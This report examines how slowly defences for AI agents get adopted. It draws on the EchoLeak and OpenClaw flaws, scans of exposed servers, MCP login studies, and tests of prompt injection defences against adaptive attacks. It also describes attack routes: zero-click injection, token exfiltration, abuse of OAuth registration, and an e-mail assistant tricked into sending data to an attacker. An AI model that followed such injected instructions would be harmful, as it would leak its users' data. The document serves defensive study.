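EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a hosted service, and only Microsoft could repair it. CVE-2026-25253, the flaw behind the one-click attack, was in OpenClaw, which people run themselves.

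| | EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | OpenClaw (CVE-2026-25253) |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the supplier | January 2025 | Less than a day before the patch |
| First fix | April 2025 | 29 or 30 January 2026 |
| Complication | Further flaws in May | A related flaw, patched on 26 February |
| Public disclosure | 11 June 2025 | The day of the patch |
| Time from report to fix | About five months | Less than a day |
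| Who had to install the fix | Nobody outside Microsoft | Every operator |

Kundu, in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, explains why EchoLeak took so long to fix. Microsoft first tried and failed to block the attack's routes through the affected applications. It had a hotfix ready by April, but its engineers discovered more vulnerabilities in May. The Decoder instead writes that Microsoft rolled out a first fix in April, which would have partly protected customers from then on. A co-founder of Aim Security, which found the flaw, said the delay was on the "very high side of something like this".

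That judgement fits the records for ordinary software. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to suppliers. The median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, counting only flaws that suppliers fixed. The fix for EchoLeak took about 150 days.

Almost none of those five months was adoption lag, because Microsoft updated its own servers and customers had nothing to install. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim Security kept the flaw secret until Microsoft had fixed it, so customers couldn't protect themselves in the meantime. Microsoft said that no customers were affected.

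Outsiders can't easily check when such a repair reached everyone. GCVE's copy of the CVE record for EchoLeak has only a dash in the affected-version field, so customers would have had to repeat the attack to confirm that the repair had reached them.

OpenClaw's maintainers were far quicker. According to the security vendor Admin By Request, they released version 2026.1.29 on 29 January, less than 24 hours after the report. *The OpenClaw security crisis*, Kasabji's analysis for the IT company Conscia, dates the release to 30 January. After the release, the delay depended on operators.

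EchoLeak was harder to fix than the OpenClaw flaw. OpenClaw's control panel took an address from a web link without checking it and sent the user's access token there, which a programmer can fix with a check in ordinary code. EchoLeak depended on how a model treated a stranger's text across several applications, so the five months it took to fix don't show that hosted services are generally slow.

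Admin By Request adds that OpenClaw patched a related flaw with the same CVE number on 26 February, in version 2026.2.25. If so, an operator who installed the January patch on the day it came out would still have needed another update four weeks later. Lbath and colleagues cite research on ordinary software in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes also failed to remove the vulnerability fully.

### How many copies of OpenClaw stayed exposed?

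Several companies scanned the internet for OpenClaw control panels in the days after the patch. None of the counts below is based on the version number of each copy, but the name on a panel helps show whether it could have been patched. The product was called Clawdbot until 27 January, then Moltbot, and became OpenClaw at about the time of the patch. A panel with an old name was almost certainly unpatched, but one with the new name was not necessarily patched, so the share of panels with the new name is an upper limit on the share with the patch.

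*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), published by the security company Hunt.io on 3 February, counted 17,470 panels with a readable name. Only 8.8% had the new name, so at least nine in ten of them were still vulnerable about five days after the patch.

Five days is very early to judge how quickly users patch. If half of all users install a patch within 41 days, and they do so at a steady pace, only about 8% will have it after five days. Hunt.io's figure is close to what one would expect for ordinary software that users update by hand, so it isn't evidence that OpenClaw's operators were unusually careless.

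Another vendor, Strobes, gives 22% for the new name, probably from a somewhat later scan. The higher share doesn't show that existing operators were updating, because new users would also raise it. With 16,000 panels under old names and 1,500 under the new one, 3,000 first-time installations of the current version would raise the new name's share from 9% to 22%, even if nobody else updated. OpenClaw was growing fast enough for this to matter. Kasabji cites the scanning company Censys, which saw exposed copies rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 between 25 and 31 January.

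Such numbers change easily in news reports, as coverage of a scan by the security company SecurityScorecard shows. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 exposed copies at 28,663 internet addresses and says that 63% of the observed deployments were vulnerable. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 copies as open to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run programs on them. That is 32% of the copies or 45% of the addresses, so the 63% must use a wider definition of "vulnerable" or a different total. Techzine's headline, *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, counts every exposed copy as vulnerable.

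An exposed copy isn't necessarily unpatched, since its owner may have installed the update and still left the panel open to the internet. Scans also miss unpatched copies that aren't exposed, such as an old version running on a laptop at home. The one-click attack still works on these copies, even if only the victim's computer can reach them, because it passes through the victim's own browser.

Later figures are inconclusive. *ASTELD* (2026), an August paper on classifying agents, repeats reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing copies, of which more than 15,000 were exploitable through known flaws. That share would be about 3%, far lower than in February, but the number of exploitable copies would be slightly higher than SecurityScorecard's 12,812. The lower share could come mostly from new installations, since the total had grown about twelvefold. Different companies may also have used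 different tests.

Measuring the adoption lag properly would require following the same copies from 29 January and recording when each one changed version. These scans didn't do that, so they don't show when half of the copies that were vulnerable in January had the patch, or whether half ever got it.

### A target that keeps moving

A patched copy of OpenClaw didn't stay safe for long. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) retrieved 602 security advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, or nearly six a day. One release can fix several flaws, so operators didn't face 602 separate updates. But anyone who updated only on the first of each month would have been running a copy with publicly known flaws most of the time.

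An operator could therefore score well on one measure and badly on another. A copy running version 2026.1.29 counts as patched against the one-click attack in a February scan, but by May it lacks three months of repairs. Anyone reporting an adoption figure needs to state whether it refers to the version that fixed a particular flaw or to the newest one.

Developers who build on such software may also hear about a flaw late. GitHub can automatically alert them to a vulnerability in a package they use, but only after its staff have reviewed the advisory. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured that wait in *Agents on the Patch Path*. They focused on advisories whose fixes showed signs of help from an AI coding agent, which were reviewed an average of 22 days after publication. For 12,951 other advisories published in the same months, the average was 19 days, down from about 35 for advisories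 from July 2022 to August 2025. A few very slow reviews may account for much of these averages. Still, a team that relies on the alerts can be almost three weeks late, even if it installs every patch on the day it is alerted.

### Companies are slow with ordinary software too

According to Lbath and colleagues, Verizon reported that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Attackers were already using these flaws, so organisations had good reason to fix them quickly. The figure doesn't show how long the successful repairs took, or how many of the other 74% had been fixed on most machines but not all. Even so, it makes slow patching of agents look fairly normal.

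Attackers often need less time than that. Lbath and colleagues studied flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record. In each year since 2022, the median gap between the record and the listing was two to five days, and 24% to 30% of the flaws were listed on or before the day of their record. Silent updates took 27 days to reach half of all computers, so even at that speed most users would have been exposed when attacks on these flaws began.

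Another widely quoted comparison concerns an earlier stage, when maintainers fix reported flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. That is a fix rate of about 4%.

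Lbath and colleagues, also counting in November, found that 629 of 5,087 flaws (12%) had been fixed. The two totals are almost identical (5,083 and 5,087), so the difference in the number fixed probably comes from different definitions of "fixed" or from counting on different days. In both counts, most of the reported flaws had no recorded fix.

Nor is 4% or 12% typical of all reports. The table uses counts from Lbath and colleagues.

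| Source of the reports | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's agent for finding flaws | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing built into a project's own workflow, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly to maintainers | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The programmes differ in age, in the software they examine and in the seriousness of the flaws they find. Anthropic's count can include flaws reported only the day before, too recently to have been fixed, while OSS-Fuzz's figure allows 90 days for each fix.

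More importantly, the ledger measures whether a fix exists, while Verizon's figure measures whether organisations repaired the flaws in their own systems. OpenClaw's fix took less than a day, but organisations may have taken months to apply it. Most flaws in Anthropic's ledger have no fix yet, so their adoption lag hasn't started.

### Logins on MCP servers

A general control has no version number, so someone has to test whether it is in place. Authentication on MCP servers is one of the easier controls to test, because a scanner can connect to a server and check whether it requires a login before giving access to its tools. If the server doesn't require one, a stranger could call a company's file search directly, without having to fool its assistant.

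*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first MCP specification, of November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone, and that the revision of 26 March 2025 made OAuth 2.1 the mandatory framework for authentication over the web. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. But *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes OAuth as optional under the specification. Both can be right if a server may choose to have no login but must use OAuth when it has one.

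Both studies tested live servers.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Fudan and Central South universities | An independent researcher at CobaltoSec |
| Date | Published in May 2026 | Scans in July 2026 |
| Sample | 7,973 remote servers | 414 of 640 confirmed servers |
| OAuth | 30.45% | 8.2% |
| Fixed token or key | 29.00% | Not counted separately |
| No authentication | 40.55% | Not counted separately |

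The two studies sampled servers differently, so OAuth use almost certainly didn't fall from 30% to 8% in a few months. Zhou and colleagues found theirs through two search engines for internet-connected devices, while Padilla combined eleven sources, including code repositories and MCP directories. Padilla also tested only some of the servers, and those that accept connections without authentication are probably easier to test. The 91.8% without OAuth in Padilla's sample may include servers that check a key instead, so the share with no protection may be lower.

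The scans behind Padilla's result took place about 16 months after the March 2025 revision, and about 34 of the 414 servers used OAuth. Sixteen months is therefore a rough lower limit on the time half of the servers in this sample take to adopt OAuth. These are public servers, which may be less carefully run than those inside companies.

Many of these servers may also be younger than the rule. In Padilla's third run, 464 servers responded, and 41.6% of them, about 193, had disappeared three days later. Nine of the missing servers had critical flaws, and Padilla can't say whether their owners repaired them or switched them off. When servers turn over this fast, adoption depends partly on the protections new servers start with, and a rising share of protected servers could mean that owners added logins or that unprotected test servers went offline.

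The share of servers without authentication also doesn't measure damage. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers and found mostly tests and demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

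A server that requires a login can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. The most common kind, found on 96.6% of the servers, was in how new client programs register. On some servers, an attacker can register a program with a return address that the attacker controls, then send an employee a link to the login page. If the employee approves the request, the server sends the authorisation code to the attacker, who may then be able to take over the account.

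The 119 servers tested are a small and unusual part of the 2,428 that used OAuth. Zhou and colleagues could test only servers that let new clients register automatically, and they had to exclude 316 servers that had strict company access controls and may well have been better protected. All 119 had a flaw, but the share among all OAuth servers could be lower.

### Permissions, sandboxes and surveys

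OWASP's advice on excessive agency is mainly about permissions, which are much harder to measure from outside. A scanner can't detect whether an e-mail assistant runs in an isolated environment, or whether its mail login also allows it to delete messages. Padilla comes closest to measuring this, reporting that the confirmed servers had 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls. But one server can offer dozens of tools, so this count doesn't give the share of servers with the problem.

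Measuring adoption lag directly would require access to the deployed systems. Researchers would compare the permissions each agent in a random sample holds with those its tasks use, then repeat the comparison a year later. Neither MCP study did this, and the OpenClaw scans couldn't have. The studies and scans give no adoption lag for narrow permissions or sandboxing, not even a lower limit like the one for OAuth.

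There is also little evidence on how much least privilege helps. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 defences against attackers who use AI to find flaws, and for least privilege they found recommendations from practitioners but no measured outcome. This doesn't justify giving an agent more access, but it does mean that a future report of "60% adoption" would not show how much harm the control had prevented.

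Surveys can cover private systems that scanners can't reach, but they are weaker evidence than inspection. A security manager who says that the company assesses AI tools before use may mean that the purchasing department fills in a form. The answer doesn't show how many tools the company assessed, whether it rejected any, or what permissions it gave the ones it approved. Some tools also bypass the assessment. Kasabji cites data from the security company Bitdefender showing that employees had installed OpenClaw on company computers without their security team's approval.

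If the share of companies that answer "yes" doubled in a year, that would be reasonable evidence that more companies have a procedure, but little evidence of whether the e-mail assistant can still open everyone's files.

### Old editions in new papers

OWASP published its latest LLM list in August 2026. The following month, King and colleagues still matched their recorded attacks to the 2025 edition, and Singh and colleagues used that edition as the framework for their survey. King and colleagues also used version 1.0 of OWASP's longer agentic taxonomy, nine months after version 1.1 came out. Chu's April 2026 survey used labels from the 2023 LLM list, about 17 months after OWASP replaced it.

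These examples illustrate that old editions stay in use, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because they aren't a random sample and don't show how many other papers from the same months had switched. Researchers also have good reasons not to switch partway through a study. A team that had already sorted 4,047 recorded sessions by the 2025 categories would gain little from re-sorting them in August, and changing the labels would make its results harder to compare with earlier work.

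Academic papers are also only indirect evidence of what matters to a company: whether its auditors and testers have moved to the new list. The papers above don't report how long audits or test suites take to adopt it. Test reports and audit questionnaires are usually shared only between a supplier and its customer. A test laboratory could measure the lag from its own files by recording which edition each report names and plotting the monthly share that name the 2026 edition.

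Even that record could make a supplier's tests look more or less current than they are. A supplier could replace the 2025 codes with the 2026 ones in an afternoon and run the same tests, without ever trying an instruction hidden in a photograph. Another might have tested with such photographs since 2025 but never updated the codes on its reports. A customer can check by asking for the list of test inputs and the date each was added.

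## Why do defences arrive late?

Defences may arrive late for at least six reasons, and several can affect the same agent at once. The table shows how much evidence supports each. Researchers have measured parts of some causes, but apparently nobody has measured how many months any of them adds to the adoption lag, so we can't rank them by the delay they produce.

| Cause | Measured | Only argued |
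|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection has no complete fix | How often attacks get past published defences | That companies hold back because of it |
| Controls make agents less useful | How people handle approval requests; how many tasks restricted agents complete | How many companies leave controls off for this reason |
| A fix passes through several organisations | Patching times for ordinary software | The wait at each link for agents |
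| Companies don't know which agents they run | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |
| Those who could prevent the harm don't bear its cost | Nothing specific to agents | All of it |
| Catalogues rarely specify a test | What seven developers said they needed | The effect on delay |

### Prompt injection has no complete fix

In SQL injection, a database runs an attacker's text as a command. Parameterised queries can stop this by keeping data separate from commands. David C explains that a language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly.

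A company therefore cannot install a complete fix. It can buy a filter for its e-mail assistant, but how much the filter helps depends on what attackers try next.

Many published defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks did badly against attackers who adapted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker that learned only whether each attempt had worked. On one model, five of the defences had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker got past four of those five at least some of the time.

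Persistence also helps attackers. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which show that attacks on coding agents succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate after a hundred would be about 99%, so some cases evidently resist repeated attempts. But a 63% success rate is still a serious risk for a company whose attacker can send a hundred e-mails.

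Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Anthropic says resistance to prompt injection was the largest improvement in its safety tests of Opus 5 as an agent. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with an additional automatic check. These results are the best reason to doubt that prompt injection will remain a serious problem. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, and the attacks were developed against an older Claude model, so they weren't adapted to the models being tested.

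Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) let the attacker adapt in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November report from Google DeepMind. Sixteen cooperating AI agents shared up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The most robust of the seven models, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attack in 66% of the scenarios, and none of the others did so in more than 10%. The researchers made the test deliberately severe. They switched off Gemini's defences outside the model, and the attacker only had to trigger an unrelated action, often a harmless one that a model has little reason to refuse. They tested no Claude models, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's. But the results do show that a model can score almost perfectly on older tests and still fail against a capable, persistent attacker.

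The lack of a complete fix can't explain all the delay, because SQL injection had one and websites were still slow to use it. According to David C, these attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when few of the many websites built on SQL had dealt with the risk.

Some protection for agents also works whether or not the model recognises an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against more than 20,000 attacks designed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary application code checked each response. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of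 the time. That test was small, with one weak model and one kind of adaptive attack. The response check in the first study also had an easier task, because finding a known secret is simpler than deciding whether a price list may go to a particular recipient. Still, developers could already use such controls if they accepted the effect on the product.

### Controls make agents less useful

People pay less attention to approval requests after seeing many of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users gradually stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure doesn't by itself prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic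 had 1,053 paid testers work through a session in which one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these numbers to promote auto mode, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, and developers may be more careful with their own code. But the stakes were as low at the start of a session as at the end, so they don't explain the decline.

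Some users turn off approval requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command whose effect the user had no good way to judge. A manager could easily misread approval figures. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

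Asking people to set rules beforehand doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and some chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. The advance rules cut the number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but they blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than approving each action did. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules.

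Yan's results also suggest that approval can work when there are few requests. Judging by the figures, people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the unwanted ones, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks were different, but 18 requests are also much easier to read than a hundred.

Narrow permissions have a different drawback, which is that they can block tools the agent turns out to need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents are valuable because they can work out how to do a task, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials from the start. For example, an e-mail assistant asked to sort out a late delivery may need the files, the calendar or the supplier's website, and nobody knows which until it has read the correspondence.

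In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of usefulness with 60 tasks in which the agent discovers some of the steps along the way. With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of attacks succeeded. Four defences that restrict what an agent may do brought attack success below 5%, but the agent completed between 0% and 30% of the tasks. The agent completed no tasks with one of these defences, which stopped every attack. The models were fairly old and the tasks were chosen to be open-ended, so an assistant that only summarises mail would lose much less. Ma, Li and colleagues, who used a wider range of tasks, also found that most of the ten defences they tested were either insecure or considerably reduced the agent's usefulness.

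Better tools might remove much of this trade-off. Companies usually assign people's permissions by role, because nobody could reset them for every task. An agent's task is given as text, so software can work out which permissions the task needs when assigning it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) finds this feasible. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, though, a task's limits can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may include requests for more access than the user intended.

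Approval fatigue may be easier to reduce. Anthropic reports that running commands in a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%, although someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. In May, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identified screening actions by risk as the only approach that promised both security and few interruptions. It found no product that used this approach. Claude Code's auto mode seems to do so, and Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

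### One fix, four organisations

Agents often depend on several suppliers. One provides the model, another maintains the framework (ready-made code for running agents), a third builds the application, and a fourth operates it.

Suppose the model provider develops a model that gives less authority to text from tools if the application marks that text. The times in this example are invented.

| Organisation | What it has to do | Weeks | Weeks so far |
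|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Test and release the new model | 6 | 6 |
| Framework maintainer | Add the marking to its next release | 5 | 11 |
| Application builder | Retest the assistant and wait for its quarterly release | 10 | 21 |
| Operator | Review the change, try it in one department, then install it everywhere | 8 | 29 |

No organisation takes longer than ten weeks, but the employees wait 29 weeks. The new model is available from the sixth week, so the adoption lag is 23 weeks. Halving the builder's time would shorten the wait by only five weeks.

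The 29-week figure also assumes that everyone acts. If a fifth of framework maintainers, a fifth of builders and a fifth of operators independently do nothing in that time, only 51% of systems (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) have the protection by the end of it.

No one seems to have measured each link for agents. The closest evidence concerns ordinary software, where patches can take months to reach most of a company's machines. Lbath and colleagues add that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, while the time from report to fix did not change noticeably. AI has therefore greatly increased the number of reported flaws without yet making fixes faster.

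Anthropic's launch of auto mode shows part of such a chain. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Customers on the Enterprise plan, and those who used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, still had to switch it on, which gave their administrators time to review it. Anthropic expected to change those defaults within about a month. On 22 October, in an update about bringing auto mode to most Claude apps, it still described the Enterprise default as a future change.

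Some of this waiting is useful, because an operator may find during a trial that an update breaks something. The chain doesn't explain every late defence. A hosted service can perform most of these steps itself, and a company can usually remove the assistant's delete function without a new model or framework.

### Agents without an owner

When a supplier announces a flaw, someone at a company that uses the product has to know the company uses it and find a person who can change it. Suppose sales bought an e-mail assistant, IT connected it to the mail server, and the contractor who chose its permissions has left. Sales and IT may each assume the other is responsible for its security.

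Mend.io claims that few companies have a reliable inventory of their AI components, but it gives no figure. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed seven developers, who said they would need clear ownership, among other things, before they could adopt a threat modelling method.

According to Anthropic's announcement, Garner Health used central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. It could do so only because it knew which agent its staff used and someone had the authority to change the settings. However, success stories in a product announcement are unlikely to be representative, and knowing about a system doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it, since companies are slow to patch even familiar servers. Comparing companies with and without a good inventory could show how much the inventory matters, but nobody appears to have done this.

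### Who pays for a leak?

The builder of an assistant can often prevent a leak more cheaply than anyone else but may lose little when one happens. In a hypothetical example, narrower permissions cost the builder €50,000 a year and prevent €200,000 of losses, of which the builder would have borne only €20,000. Adding the control leaves the builder €30,000 worse off, even though it would make everyone together €150,000 better off.

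The same can happen inside a company. A developer who approves an agent's requests without reading them may meet a deadline, while the employer or its customers bear the loss if something goes wrong. The delivery pressure in *Let the Agent Do It?* is consistent with this, but the study doesn't show how often such incentives delay security controls.

Charging for a defence can also discourage people from using it. Auto mode uses extra tokens to check each tool call, and individual and team customers paid for those tokens until Anthropic dropped the charge on 7 August 2026. The amounts were small, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the charge had discouraged anyone.

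Suppliers do have some reasons to prevent harm to others. Anthropic pays for outside tests and advertises the results, presumably because it expects security to attract customers. Large customers can also demand compensation in their contracts. These pressures do less to protect people who aren't customers, such as a job applicant whose letter is among the files the assistant can search.

### A risk without a test

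Catalogues help make people aware of a risk, which David C considers a key first step. Some courses on building AI systems still leave out prompt injection. But the developers surveyed by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also wanted checklists, short training sessions and a connection to their ticketing system. One said the ticketing connection "alone would make a huge difference".

A developer's ticket needs a condition for closing it, which "Apply least privilege" doesn't provide. A testable condition would be "In 50 trials with hidden instructions, the assistant sends nothing to an address the employee didn't supply." OWASP's entries give advice but seldom include a condition this specific. Even researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which proposes measuring the share of attacks stopped, wrongly refused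 actions, the burden on users and the time added.

An audit based on an old edition of a catalogue can delay defences further, because the company then has no deadline for testing whatever the newer edition added. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

A catalogue with precise tests could make defences look better than they are. Suppliers would tune their products to those tests, and the *AutoDojo* results show that a good score against fixed attacks can mean little. Catalogue makers may therefore be right to describe the risk and leave the tests to organisations that can update them every few weeks. Builders would still need to find those tests, and many small companies probably wouldn't look for them.

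### When is it reasonable to wait?

Given this record, a company could decide to wait before buying defences. Most of the twelve that Nasr and colleagues tested would have given it little protection against a determined attacker. A demonstrated attack may also never become common, and the low incident count for prompt injection could seem to support that.

Suppose a filter costs €40,000 to install and has an even chance of becoming worthless within a year. Buying it now wastes €20,000 on average. Suppose also that the company faces a 2% chance of a €500,000 loss while it waits, and that the filter would stop half of such attacks. Waiting then costs €5,000 on average, so it is better than buying now. But if the assistant can also pay invoices and the possible loss is €5 million, waiting costs €50,000 on average, and buying now is better. These numbers are invented, and a real company would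 find the 2% especially hard to estimate.

The evidence supports this argument best for products that try to recognise attacks, because their value can fall quickly. In the DeepMind tests, an unchanged Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 73% of scenarios when the attacker used the same model, but in only 34% when the attacker used Gemini 4 Argon.

The case for waiting is much weaker when the defence is to remove unused tools or replace a full login with a read-only one. These changes take little work, are easy to reverse, and work however the attacker words the message. There is no reason to expect a better version next year. Waiting is easier to defend when a restriction would remove functions that staff need, as many restrictions did in *AgentDyn*.

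Low incident counts are a poor reason to wait, since many attacks never reach a public database. The history of SQL injection is another reason not to wait. David C writes that better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks, and warns that prompt injection could follow the same pattern as developers build generative AI into most applications. A company that gives its assistant more access every few months while waiting for better defences increases its possible loss.

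The company could instead let its assistant summarise mail now and postpone the risky function, automatic sending, until it has a control it trusts. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of a language model.

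## What shortens the delay?

Faster catalogue releases warn builders sooner, and a supplier that hosts its own product can fix it for every customer at once. But neither helps when a builder reads the warning and still leaves a mail plug-in with full access. A safe default might help in that case, because it protects the product unless someone deliberately changes the setting. Web developers have worked with such defaults for about twenty years.

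### How SQL injection became harder to write

In the late 1990s, web programmers often built database queries by pasting a visitor's input into SQL. Parameterised queries already prevented injection, but programmers had to know about the problem and choose them every time.

PHP, the language of many early websites, first tried a default called magic quotes, which altered input by putting a backslash before every quotation mark. It turned O'Brien into O\'Brien and did not stop injections that needed no quotation mark. PHP's maintainers removed it in 2012.

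Changing the tools that programmers normally use worked better. In Django, a web framework released in 2005, a programmer looking up customers named O'Brien usually writes no SQL. The framework writes the query and passes the name to the database separately. Programmers can still write unsafe SQL by hand, but the safe way is now less work. PHP added a similar interface in 2005, and ten years later it removed its old MySQL functions, which had no parameterised queries.

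OWASP's original Top 10, for web applications in general, gives a rough picture of what happened next.

| Edition | Entry | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Command Injection Flaws | 6 |
| 2004 | Injection Flaws | 6 |
| 2007 | Injection Flaws | 2 |
| 2010, 2013 and 2017 | Injection | 1 |
| 2021 | Injection, now including cross-site scripting | 3 |
| 2025 | Injection | 5 |

Injection kept first place in OWASP's ranking until 2021, about 16 years after Django appeared, partly because a new default mainly protects new software. Old websites stay vulnerable until someone rewrites them. Injection's later fall is encouraging because it happened even though OWASP had just widened the category. But a risk also falls in the ranking when other risks grow, and developers gained better scanners and training in the same years, so we can't tell from the ranking how much the frameworks contributed. Injection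 still had more CVE records than any other category in the 2025 edition.

A few framework maintainers protected thousands of developers from SQL injection by changing a default, without those developers having to read OWASP's list. Maintainers of agent frameworks for language models are in the same position, but they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to offer. A filter that tries to clean retrieved text is more like PHP's magic quotes than a parameterised query.

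Safe defaults for agents therefore have to cover the system around the model. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes two rules of thumb. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use an agent that has all three to steal data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" lets an agent have two of the three without supervision but requires a human in the loop for all three. The e-mail assistant has all three, so a framework that applied this rule by default would require approval for sending as soon as the developer had connected the inbox and the file search.

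Nobody appears to have measured how such a default affects losses, and a badly chosen one can help the attacker. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor (CVE-2026-22708) that let an attacker alter the agent's environment so that normally harmless commands such as "git branch" ran malicious code. Cursor made this easier by automatically approving commands on its permitted list.

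### A checkpoint outside the model

A rule enforced outside the model works even when the model has been fooled, and systems such as Progent have greatly reduced successful attacks in tests. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, the major coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, already have "hooks", points at which other software can intercept an action. But a company that uses three agents may have to write the same rule in three different ways.

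The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt to make these hooks uniform. Its first public version, 0.1.0, came out on 27 May 2026, and OWASP announced on 2 September that the project had received it as a donation. It has three parts:

- **Instrument** defines when hooks fire, for instance when an agent calls a tool, saves something to memory or starts another agent.
- **Trace** defines how to record each decision, in formats that security teams' monitoring systems already read.
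- **Inspect** defines a live inventory of the agent's models, tools and memory stores. This could help companies that don't know what their agents contain.

In *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, Fogel (2026) of the security company Pillar, a founding contributor, explains how a hook works. Before an action runs, the software hosting the agent sends the details to a separate "guardian", which decides what happens. In the e-mail attack, the check could go like this:

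1. The model produces a call to the sending tool, with the price list as the content and the attacker's address as the recipient.
2. The host holds the call and gives the guardian the tool's name, its arguments, the identity the agent is using and the earlier turns of the conversation.
3. The guardian applies the company's rule, which forbids messages to any address that the employee didn't supply.
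4. It returns "deny", and the host never calls the tool.
5. The host records the refusal, so the security team can look for the message that caused it.

The Agent Control Standard's launch announcement lists three verdicts, "allow", "deny" and "modify", and Fogel adds asking and deferring. With "modify", the guardian could remove an attachment and let the rest of the message be sent.

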